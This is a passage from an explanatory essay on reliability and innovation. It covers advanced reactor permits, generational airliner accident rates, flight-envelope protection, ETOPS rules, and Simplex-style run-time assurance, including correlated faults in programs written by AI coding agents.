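Gas-cooled reactors have a longer record. British power stations cooled with carbon dioxide have run for more than 1,000 reactor-years, but most of that experience doesn't apply to the helium-cooled designs now on offer, which run hotter and use different fuel. Two earlier helium-cooled reactors did less well. The owners of Fort St. Vrain in Colorado shut it down after repeated operating problems, and a German plant that used pebble-shaped fuel closed after only a few years.

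### Where the leading projects stand

In 2020 the US Department of Energy chose two designs for full-scale demonstration: Natrium and the Xe-100, a helium-cooled reactor from the company X-energy. It wanted both running within seven years. Lyman thought this far too fast and urged the department to suspend the programme until the NRC decided whether each design needed a prototype. In the 1990s the NRC's staff had wanted prototypes for both types of reactor and had said that the gas-cooled one must be at an isolated site.

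The NRC approved Natrium's construction permit on 4 March 2026. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the NRC found no safety reason to refuse it. The agency cited the reactor's shutdown system, its earthquake protection and its low-pressure coolant, which provides no force to drive radioactive material out of the reactor. The low pressure is an advantage over water coolant, but it doesn't address Lyman's point about boiling.

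The permit allows TerraPower to build its Natrium plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC stressed that it had not approved the design, and the company needs a separate licence to operate the plant. Natrium is also the first power reactor to use a new licensing method that relies on risk calculations throughout. Its licensing therefore depends more on those calculations than it did for older reactors, although there is less experience to check them against.

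Work on the plant officially began on 23 April, according to Power Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026). The permit gives a completion date of February 2031, but TerraPower still says 2030 in a press release that Shanahan (2026) reposted as *NRC Approves the Natrium(R) Reactor Construction Permit*. Either date is at least three years after the original target. The plant therefore has two of the traits Rickover used to identify a practical reactor: it is being built now, and it is behind schedule.

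The Xe-100 got its construction permit in November 2026. The permit allows four reactors at the chemical company Dow's Seadrift site in Texas and is the first American permit for a reactor of this type in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Lyman doubted that industrial companies would want a reactor next door, and the choice of site counts against that prediction. The site is also a working chemical plant, not the isolated site that the NRC's staff once had in mind.

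The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called this reactor the third advanced reactor to get a construction permit in 2026 (*NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026). Earlier in the year, it approved construction of a reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a 14-month review (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). The Clinch River reactor is smaller and simpler than most existing plants, but it still uses ordinary water.

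These decisions came quickly. The NRC had planned to spend 27 months reviewing Natrium and took 18. TerraPower credits Congress, President Trump's executive orders and its thorough application. At the signing ceremony, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, promised that the agency would "not be an impediment to nuclear innovation", according to SweetwaterNOW's *Signing Day for TerraPower Permit Marked as Historic Day for Nuclear Energy*. Lyman had already called the NRC a far weaker regulator than it was in the 1990s. Energy Central's *UCS debunks the Gates sodium-cooled fast reactor* reports that he opposed the Natrium permit and thought the plant was very unlikely ever to operate.

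A quick review can still be careful, but a regulator bases a permit on drawings and calculations, and neither reactor has yet produced any power. The operating licence will be a better test if the NRC is willing to delay it. In the meantime, Lyman sensibly suggested giving the first plants leak-tight buildings, emergency generators and powered cooling systems, even if the designers think them unnecessary. These additions could keep the first failure of the passive systems from becoming a catastrophe, though the owners will have wasted some money if the passive systems work as promised.

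### Whether the early choice of water was a mistake

Some supporters of the new designs respond to the argument for established systems by saying that the Navy's preference for water-cooled reactors spread to civilian power, and that the world then spent decades perfecting a reactor with a basic weakness. Economists call this lock-in, which happens when a technology gets ahead early, attracts money and experience, and becomes too hard to displace even if a rival could have been better.

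When President Eisenhower wanted a civilian nuclear power station, Rickover got the job and used a water-cooled reactor because the water-cooled Nautilus was ahead of the Seawolf. The station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and Loewen traces today's American fleet back to that decision. After that, operators gained experience mostly with water-cooled reactors. Lyman notes that American light-water plants took three decades to raise their average output from 50% to 90% of capacity. A rival design with two or three demonstration plants never had the chance to improve through such long use.

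Rickover testified that sodium was too dangerous for a ship but might have advantages on land. A submarine has a cramped hull, a crew sleeping near the reactor and an ocean all around it. A power station has none of these, so the success of water cooling at sea was only partial evidence for using it on land.

The charge is weaker for the accidents. Every fission reactor produces heat after it shuts down, whatever its coolant. Water-cooled reactors are often harder to cool in an emergency because their coolant is under pressure and can boil away, as it did at Three Mile Island, where it escaped through a stuck valve. A pool of sodium at low pressure would not have drained that way. At Fukushima, a reactor that could lose its heat to the surrounding air might have survived without electricity if the earthquake and tsunami had left its air ducts clear.

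Size matters as much as the coolant. Shippingport produced 236 megawatts of heat, and a large modern reactor produces 3,400. Just after shutting down, the modern reactor still gives off 6 or 7% of that, more than 200 megawatts, nearly as much as Shippingport at full power. The industry scaled a design that had worked at a modest size up to 14 times the power. It could have kept water as the coolant and built smaller reactors that were much easier to cool.

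The American government also funded rival sodium-cooled and gas-cooled demonstration plants for years, but the owners of several abandoned them after breakdowns or accidents. If the world had built 400 sodium-cooled reactors in the 1970s, it would probably have avoided Three Mile Island but had some sodium accidents instead, and nobody can say whether the overall safety record would have been better.

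Lock-in has not stopped water-cooled reactors from improving. The AP1000 has passive cooling, and Lyman thinks that light-water reactors can adopt nearly all the innovations that the new designs offer. But lock-in has left the world with less information about other designs. If governments had kept a few small sodium and gas reactors running at remote sites since the 1960s, buyers today would have decades of relevant experience to draw on. Governments can fund such trials while still preferring the reliable system for the main job, and that preference is much harder to defend without the trials.

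## When added capability prevents accidents in aviation

Reactors have had too few accidents to show whether the newest designs are safer. Airliners made about 35 million flights in 2025 alone, so their safety record is far more informative. The newest generation of jets has the lowest accident rate, which is the best evidence against always preferring the older system.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, which covers 1958 to 2025, sorts jets into four generations. The first had dials and simple autopilots, and the second had better autopilots. The third added electronic displays and a computer that helps the crew navigate. The fourth, which began with the Airbus A320, is fly-by-wire, and its computers can limit how the pilot maneuvers the aircraft. The table gives ten-year average rates per million flights. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft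 or damages it beyond economic repair.

| Generation | First service | Decade ending | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | early 1980s | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| Second | 1964 | late 2000s | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| Third | 1980 | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 1988 | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Only the last two rows cover the same years. The others also reflect the training, airports and air traffic control of their time.

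Airbus links the improvement to particular kinds of accident. Loss of control in flight caused 32% of fatal accidents over the past 20 years, more than any other category. The rate of these accidents is 91% lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for the third generation. The second-largest category is collisions with terrain by aircraft that were under control, and their rate fell by 87% from the second generation to the third. Fourth-generation aircraft had no fatal accidents of either kind between 2016 and 2025.

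### How flight-envelope protection works

A wing gives more lift as its angle to the oncoming air, the angle of attack, increases. Beyond a certain angle, the air stops following the wing's upper surface and much of the lift disappears. This is called a stall. In an aircraft with conventional controls, a pilot who keeps pulling back on the control column can stall the wing, even if a warning sounds or the column shakes.

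Flight-envelope protection does. On an Airbus it works in four steps:

1. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, and probes measure the airspeed. There are several of each.
2. The flight computers compare the readings and calculate how close the aircraft is to a stall.
3. In ordinary flight, the pilot's stick tells the computers how sharply to turn the nose up or down, and they move the control surfaces to match.
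4. Near the stall, the stick sets the angle of attack instead. Even if the pilot pulls it all the way back, the computers hold the wing just short of stalling. They can also bring the engines to full thrust.

Similar limits keep the pilot from banking too steeply, flying too fast or overstressing the airframe. The protection prevents accidents in which a distracted crew lets the speed drop too low, or a startled pilot pulls too hard. It also helps a pilot who must climb to avoid a mountain, because pulling the stick fully back gives nearly all the lift the wing can produce. The Boeing 777 and 787, which Airbus also counts as fourth-generation, have a milder version that makes the controls heavier near the limit but lets the pilot exceed it.

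### How terrain warning works

Crews who fly a working aircraft into the ground are usually in cloud or darkness and wrong about where they are. The first warning systems used a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if that height was shrinking too fast, so they gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead.

The modern version, the Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS), locates the aircraft on a stored map of ground heights and checks whether its projected flight path meets the ground. The crew typically gets a first alert about a minute before the predicted impact and an instruction to pull up about 30 seconds before. The system only warns, so the pilots still have to act.

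Airbus credits the 87% jointly to terrain warning, electronic displays and navigation computers, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Over the past 20 years, the share of flights with both terrain warning and a navigation computer rose from 68% to 99%, while the rate of fatal terrain collisions fell by 94%. Because airlines could add terrain warning to aircraft they already owned, they could get much of that benefit without buying a new type.

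### Whether the technology deserves the credit

Airbus sells fourth-generation aircraft, and its jets made 79% of that generation's flights in 2025, so it is largely comparing its own products with other companies' older ones. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture.

The gap in hull-loss rates between regions is many times larger than the gap between aircraft generations. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 0.19 hull losses per million departures for North American operators between 2016 and 2025, and 11.63 for those in Western and Central Africa, though the African figure comes from only six accidents, none of them fatal.

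Differences in where aircraft fly can make two equally safe types look very different. Suppose both types have 0.1 accidents per million flights in a safe region and 2 per million in a dangerous one. If the newer type makes 1% of its flights in the dangerous region and the older type makes 10%, their overall rates are about 0.12 and 0.29 per million, so the older type looks more than twice as dangerous.

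Fatal accidents are a better measure than hull losses, because aircraft age also distorts the hull-loss figures. An old aircraft isn't worth much, so owners scrap it after damage they would have repaired on a new one.

Still, some of the improvement must be real. Over the last decade, third-generation aircraft had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights. Fourth-generation aircraft had none in that decade, and they made 21 million flights in 2025 alone. At the third generation's rate, 100 million flights would produce about six such accidents. The chance of having none would be about 1 in 400, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference.

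Runway accidents give a rough idea of how much factors other than flight-envelope protection reduced loss-of-control accidents. The fourth generation's rate of fatal runway excursions, in which the aircraft runs off the runway, is 60% lower than the third's. Only 18% of the world's airliners have the system that Airbus sells to prevent overruns, so most of that reduction probably has other causes, such as better airlines, better airports and newer brakes. If those causes also prevented 60% of loss-of-control accidents, 40 out of every 100 would remain, but only nine do. Flight-envelope protection would then have prevented about three-quarters of those 40. This assumes that the other causes affect both kinds of accident equally, which nobody has shown.

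### Comparing individual types

Boeing counts accidents by type, which makes fairer comparisons possible. These are lifetime rates per million departures.

| Type | Airbus's generation | Hull losses with deaths | All hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 727 | Second | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| Airbus A310 | Third | 1.89 | 2.52 |
| MD-11 | Third | 1.86 | 3.41 |
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | Third | 0.27 | 0.88 |
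| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | Third | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Third | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320 family | Fourth | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Airbus A320neo | Fourth | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Newer airliners don't always have better safety records. The A310 and MD-11 both had worse records than the older 727, although they made only about 5 million and 3 million flights, and many of those flights carried cargo.

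The most useful comparison is between the A320 family and the 737-600 to -900. They do the same job for similar airlines, but only the A320 has flight-envelope protection. Their rates of fatal hull losses are almost the same, though the A320's rate also covers about ten earlier years, when flying was more dangerous. Much of the third generation's high average rate therefore comes from its oldest models.

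This result is consistent with flight-envelope protection preventing accidents. If it prevents three-quarters of loss-of-control accidents, and these are a third of all fatal accidents, it lowers the total by about a quarter. The A320 family has had 14 fatal hull losses and this group of 737s has had 11. With so few accidents, the A320's true rate could be anywhere from less than half the 737's to about twice as high, so a difference of a quarter would be too small to detect.

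Airbus and Boeing both leave out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. Including it would hardly change the fourth generation's accident rate, but it would add more than a fifth to the 1,115 deaths on board that Boeing counts for the past decade.

### The first years of a new type

Airbus's graphs start in each generation's tenth year and show ten-year averages, so they don't show the early years separately. Accident rates in those years can be much higher. An A320 crashed at an air show in 1988, and two more crashed on airline flights in 1990 and 1992. At the A320 family's lifetime rate of 0.07 fatal crashes per million flights, two fatal airline crashes would take about 29 million flights. All the world's jets made only about 16 million flights in 1995, so the A320's early rate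 must have been many times higher than its lifetime rate.

Investigators thought the crews in the two airline crashes had probably set the automatic descent incorrectly, a new kind of mistake that the new cockpit had made possible. The 737 MAX had both of its fatal crashes within two years of entering service.

Early trouble with new aircraft types is common enough to plan for, but some types have started well. Boeing lists no hull losses for the A220, the A380 or the A330neo, though the last two have made relatively few flights.

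### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes the next four and a half minutes.

The airspeed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law", the mode with full protection, to "alternate law". *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* explains that this change removed flight-envelope protection. The designers had a good reason for the change, because computers that act on a false reading can force a healthy aircraft into a dive, as happened on the 737 MAX.

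The captain was on a rest break. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other co-pilot noticed the loss of airspeed readings and the change to alternate law, and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but when the stall warning began to sound continuously, he applied full thrust and pulled up again. The aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet, stalled and started to fall.

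All three speed displays had been wrong for at most about a minute. But the aircraft was soon flying so slowly, and at such a high angle of attack, that the computers rejected the speed measurements as invalid, and the stall warning stopped after 54 seconds. When the co-pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. A ground-proximity warning to pull up sounded in the last eleven seconds, but pulling up could not help an aircraft that had already stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

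Neither co-pilot had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in his original A320 training at Air France, though each had done one such exercise in a simulator during the 2008–09 season. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had recognised deficiencies in the airspeed probes, and work to replace them began two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to require the replacement.

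The accident shows the main drawback of this kind of protection. The autopilot, the protection and the speed displays all depended on the same probes, so the crew lost all three at once. They had to fly by hand at high altitude, which airline pilots rarely do, just when it was hardest to understand what was wrong. In December 2014 an AirAsia A320 also lost its protections, stalled and crashed into the Java Sea.

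These crashes don't outweigh the benefit. Fourth-generation aircraft have made more than 293 million flights, so two accidents amount to less than 0.01 per million flights. The third generation's recent rate for all fatal loss-of-control accidents is 0.06 per million. Airbus's 91% figure also covers the whole history of both generations, so it should already include crashes that followed a loss of protection. Airlines can reduce the remaining risk by training crews to fly without the protection.

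### How twin-engine aircraft earned the right to cross oceans

A new capability can do great harm if everyone gets it at once. A regulator can instead release it in stages, as with the rules for flying twin-engine airliners over oceans.

American rules had long kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time, on one engine, of an adequate airport, while aircraft with three or four engines could go further. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Boeing that it would be a cold day in hell before he let twins fly long routes over water. But engines had become much more reliable, and twins burned less fuel, so airlines kept asking. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed the limit. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes on some North Pacific flights,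 and in 2007 it created a general way to get approval for more than 180.

Each step depended on how often crews had to shut down an engine in flight. The aircraft rules in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* set these limits:

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the second engine |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
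| 300 minutes, as an example | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 |

The last column multiplies the shutdown rate by the hours the aircraft must fly on one engine. The danger of each diversion fell slightly as the permitted distance grew.

The risk of losing both engines on a flight is far smaller than the risk of losing the second during a diversion, because the first engine has to fail too. Defense Daily calculates that at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, an engine stops on about one in 6,200 eight-hour flights. The chance that the second engine then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 33,000. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 200 million flights, or one in 1.6 billion flight hours, which meets aviation's target of no more than one in a billion flight hours.

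That calculation assumes the two engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel can stop both, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each engine. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the risk would be more than 30 times higher. The FAA therefore limits when one person can do the same maintenance job on both engines.

Under the usual procedure, a new combination of aircraft and engine has to complete 250,000 engine-hours before approval. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, it would have about five shutdowns in that time, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. An engine with exactly five could have a true rate as high as 0.042 at 95% confidence. The manufacturer also has to investigate each shutdown and, if the rate is still too high, correct the causes it can identify. Airlines normally need a year of experience with the aircraft before flying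 it 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at that distance before flying 180.

The FAA continues to monitor the world fleet's shutdown rate after approval. If the rate rises above the limit, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it and can withdraw the approval.

These rules work because shutdowns of a single engine are common enough to count and nearly always survivable, so regulators can learn from hundreds of them without waiting for both engines on a plane to fail.

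The FAA let Boeing seek faster approval for the 777, without the usual service record, if ground and flight tests showed that the aircraft did not repeat the design flaws of earlier ones. The agency originally also required a demonstration of 1,000 flight cycles, but the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003) replaced this with a demonstration under the conditions of long overwater flights. Such tests can miss unfamiliar faults, so the system for reporting and fixing problems has to continue after the aircraft enters service, as the FAA requires.

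By 2004, twin-engine jets were making more than 1,000 of these extended flights a day, up from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985, and their engines had less than half the shutdown rate of the 1980s. Some of that improvement would have happened without the rules, but they gave manufacturers and airlines a strong reason to find the cause of every shutdown.

The older rules did not require three- and four-engine aircraft to carry enough fuel to reach a diversion airport, though a fire, a sick passenger or a loss of cabin pressure can force any aircraft to land. Operators of these aircraft objected to new rules, saying that 35 years of experience showed the rules were unnecessary. The FAA replied that airlines were now flying over the poles more often and that the US military had abandoned diversion airfields such as Adak and Wake Island. The agency extended many of the requirements to three-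 and four-engine passenger aircraft, but only on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport.

### More power and fewer failures

Capability and reliability rose together in jet engines. One engine on the largest 777 produces more than five times the thrust of all four engines on the first Comet combined. Jet engines are also far more reliable than the large piston engines they replaced.

Jet engines are more dependable than piston engines partly because they are mechanically simpler. The main parts of a jet engine just spin, while a large piston engine has many cylinders, each with a piston and valves that change direction thousands of times a minute. Engineers still needed decades of experience with jet engines in service to make them as dependable as they are today.

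The greater reliability also weakened the case for having more engines. *Turbine Pilot*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that supporters of long twin-engine flights consider them safer than flights with three or four engines, citing newer twins' better engines, additional backup systems and lower accident rates. If the engines are equally reliable, a four-engine aircraft has twice as many engine failures as a twin. The extra engines help after a failure, but each can also catch fire or throw out broken parts.

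### Choosing between an old type and a new one

How much safety an airline gains from a new aircraft type depends on which type it replaces. Suppose a new type would match the A320 family's rate of 0.07 fatal hull losses per million flights if its design were sound, but might have a hidden fault that adds an illustrative 3 per million until someone finds it. An airline replacing 737-300s, which have a rate of 0.27, gains from the switch as long as the chance of the fault is below about 7%. For an airline replacing 737-800s, which have a rate of 0.08, the chance has to be below about 0.3%.

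The first airline has a safety reason to buy, but the benefit is smaller than these numbers suggest because the 737-300's lifetime accident rate includes the 1980s and 1990s, when flying was more dangerous. The second airline would gain almost no safety by buying, so it can wait while others find the early faults. Either airline should first check whether it can add the useful part of the new technology to its existing aircraft, as many airlines did with terrain warning systems.

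Some airline has to fly a new aircraft type first. It can start on routes close to good airports, with crews who have practised flying without the automatic protections, and move to harder routes as the aircraft's safety record grows.

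## Letting a simple system limit a complex one

Designers can sometimes avoid choosing between a reliable system and a more capable one by using both. Power steering makes a heavy car easy to turn, but a mechanical link still joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, so the driver can still steer, with more effort, if the power fails. The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on slides by the computer scientist Lui Sha, uses this example to separate what a system must do, which is to keep the driver in control of the steering, from what its users would like it to do, which is to make steering easy.

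Sha applied the idea to software that controls machines. His 2001 article described the Simplex architecture, which has three parts, according to Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about the article:

1. **A simple controller.** Engineers build it with well-understood methods, a minimal operating system and proven hardware. It only has to keep the machine safe and stable. Sha calls it the high-assurance controller.
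2. **A complex controller.** This high-performance controller runs the machine in normal use. It can include parts that are hard to verify, such as neural networks.
3. **Switching logic.** It gives control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover.

The switching logic can work out whether the machine would still be recoverable after a command from the complex controller, and reject the command if it might not be. It does not need to check whether the command is correct. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* contrasts this with sorting a list, where a computer can run a fast, unverified program, check the result, and fall back on a slow, verified program if the result is wrong or late. Nobody can check a steering command that way, because there may be no known right answer.

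The complex controller can be a person, as in Sha's example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify that the patient will use the button correctly, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

### The recoverable region of a pendulum

An inverted pendulum is a rod hinged to a cart, which keeps the rod upright by moving underneath it, like a person balancing a broom on their hand. Sha's group built one that users could control over the internet with their own programs. Users could deliberately put faults in these programs, and the system would detect that control was getting worse and take over before the pendulum fell.

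Suppose the rod is light, with a weight at the top, and leans at a small angle θ. If its length is l and the cart accelerates at a, then

θ″ = (g/l) × θ − a/l

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ″ is the rate at which the rod's turning speed changes. Gravity tips the rod further over, and the cart can counter it only up to its greatest acceleration, A. With ω = √(g/l) and θ′ for the turning speed, the rod is recoverable only if

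|θ + θ′/ω| < A/g

Beyond that limit, the rod falls faster than the cart can catch it. For a rod one metre long and a cart that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the limit is 11.7 degrees. A controller can recover a rod that is motionless at 8 degrees. If the rod is at 8 degrees and falling at 20 degrees a second, the left side comes to 14.4 degrees, and no controller can recover it. A monitor that measured only the angle could not distinguish these two cases.

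The handover to the simple controller has to start before the combined value reaches its limit. Suppose the complex controller fails by driving the cart at full acceleration in the wrong direction, and switching takes 0.05 seconds. In that time the combined value can rise from 8.3 degrees to the limit of 11.7 degrees, so the switching logic must act by the time the value reaches 8.3 degrees.

Real carts also have a top speed and a track of limited length. Foo describes how engineers draw all such limits as a region with flat sides, then look for the largest ellipsoid inside it where the simple controller can keep the machine. From any point in that ellipsoid, the simple controller can also bring the machine back to its target. The system switches to the simple controller at the edge of the ellipsoid, because at the outer limits it could be too late to stop the machine from crossing them.

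This calculation needs a good model of the machine. Engineers at chemical plants often lack one, so they may have to find the region by experiment. For aircraft, *Safe maneuvering envelope estimation based on a physical approach* lists wind tunnels, flight tests and detailed computer models among the usual methods.

### The Boeing 777

Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its flight-control hardware has three channels, each with three different makes of processor, and its software has two control programs. Boeing wrote the normal program for the 777, and it gives the best handling over a wide range of conditions. The secondary program is based on the older 747's control laws, which turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Sha wants the normal program to keep the aircraft in states that the secondary program could still control.

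The secondary program is complex in the everyday sense, but Sha calls it simple because he counts only the complexity that engineers still have to check, and the 747's control laws had been in use for more than 25 years. By that measure, a long service record makes a system simpler, so an established system is a natural backup for a newer one. But the 747's record came from a different aircraft, and as Ariane 5 showed, engineers have to check that such a record still applies.

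The 777 also matches Simplex less closely than Sha's account suggests. Its computers change to the secondary mode when they lose important data or develop internal faults, not when the aircraft approaches the edge of a calculated region.

### Sha's formula for complexity and effort

Sha starts from three assumptions: complexity causes faults, the last faults are much harder to find than the early ones, and every budget is limited. A simple formula that fits them is

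R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the reliability over a time t, C is the complexity, E is the development effort and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

The University of Illinois lecture poses exercises about a component that fails once in ten years on average when C and E are both 1. A single version therefore has a reliability of e^(−0.1), or 0.905, over a year. If the developers split the same budget among three versions, each version's failure rate triples and its reliability falls to e^(−0.3), or 0.741. A majority vote works when at least two of the three do, which has a probability of

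0.741³ + 3 × 0.741² × (1 − 0.741) = 0.833

So three versions are worse than one. Suppose the developers instead spend half the budget on the complex version and half on a backup with a tenth of the complexity. The complex version's yearly failure probability rises to 18%, but the backup's is 2%. If the two fail independently and the switch always works, both fail in about 0.4% of years.

| How the developers spend one budget | Chance of losing the critical function in a year |
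|---|---|
| One complex version | 9.5% |
| Three complex versions with a majority vote | 16.7% |
| One complex version and a simple backup | 0.4% |

The backup is so effective because it has less to do. However, users lose the complex version's extra features in 18% of years instead of 9.5%. The switch doesn't have to be perfect. In this example, it would have to miss half of the complex version's failures to make the pair as unreliable as the single version.

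These figures are illustrations, since Sha chose the formula for its simplicity. The formula also favors a single version less often than its users sometimes report. Foo's slides conclude that one version beats three nearly all the time, and *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) also reports that Sha's answer is almost always to build one. But if the single version's failure probability is below about 4.4%, three versions on the same budget do better. At 1%, for example, a vote among the three would fail only about 0.26% of the time. Safety-critical software has to be at least that reliable, so the case against voting depends on whether the versions fail independently.

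### Why separately written programs fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among the programs' results decides the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

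They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

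The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred in programs from both universities. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were very similar.

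Some simple arithmetic shows how hard inputs make failures coincide. Suppose each program fails on 1 input in 1,000. If every input is equally difficult, two programs fail together on 1 in a million. Now suppose all the failures come from the hardest 1% of inputs, on which each program has a 10% chance of failing. The average failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, but two programs now fail together on

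0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The programmers don't have to copy each other for this to happen.

Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. They suggested that designers of life-critical systems wait for more evidence before using it.

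*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and got a similar result. The agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the acceptance test. In a million new tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the fifteen launch conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

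Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. Better testing might therefore have achieved much of the gain. Coding agents also make extra versions cheap, which weakens Sha's objection that diversity uses up the budget. The shared faults remain, however. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs because at least two members had the same fault.

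Developers can't avoid the problem by proving that their own versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability life-critical systems need, because the test would be as impractically long as the one for a single program. According to the National Academies, the staff of the US nuclear regulator have treated software design errors as a credible cause of simultaneous failures since at least 1992.

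Two versions of a program can still help detect a fault when there is a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the flap controls, and the crew could land safely without them. Both designs worked without identifying which program was right, but they couldn't detect a mistake that both programs made.

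### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call the general method run-time assurance. A simple, verified monitor and backup take over when a complex controller nears an unsafe state. ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. Under the standard, developers surround the complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. They must verify these parts as thoroughly as the risk demands, but they can hold the complex function to looser requirements.

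Airliners already had a similar division of labour. Sha points out that an autopilot may meet Level A, the strictest level of the software guidelines, while the guidance system that sets its course is too complex to meet any level above C. The autopilot has to keep the aircraft safe even if the guidance is wrong.

The US Air Force has used a collision-avoidance system of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It uses a stored terrain map, as airliners' warning systems do, but if the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up by itself. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including one who passed out in a hard turn. The pilot is the complex controller in this case. The system intervenes only at the last moment because pilots would switch off a backup that kept interrupting them.

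The method suits learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training instead of written rules, because engineers can't verify them line by line. In May and June 2025, Saab flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. On the third flight, Centaur manoeuvred against a real opposing aircraft. A pilot on board could take over, and the Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its mission software. Three successful flights are very weak evidence about how often Centaur fails, so the safety of the tests depended on the pilot and the software separation.

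A backup could also change the result of the earlier hypothetical comparison, in which a possible hidden fault gave the new system an expected failure rate of 5 in 10,000 a year. If a backup caught 80% of its dangerous failures, the new system would be as safe as the established one, and if it caught 99%, 20 times safer. Owners can also learn from each time the backup takes over, which happens much more often than a disaster, just as aviation regulators learn from single-engine shutdowns.

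### What the method needs

The switching logic needs accurate readings of where the machine is relative to the safe region. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory fleet of small cars that sometimes collided because a camera system reported their positions wrongly. Crenshaw's Simplex version of the camera system also reported how uncertain each position was, and a car stopped if the uncertainty was too high. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so without reliable readings its protection has to either switch off, as on Air France 447, or risk acting on a false value, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

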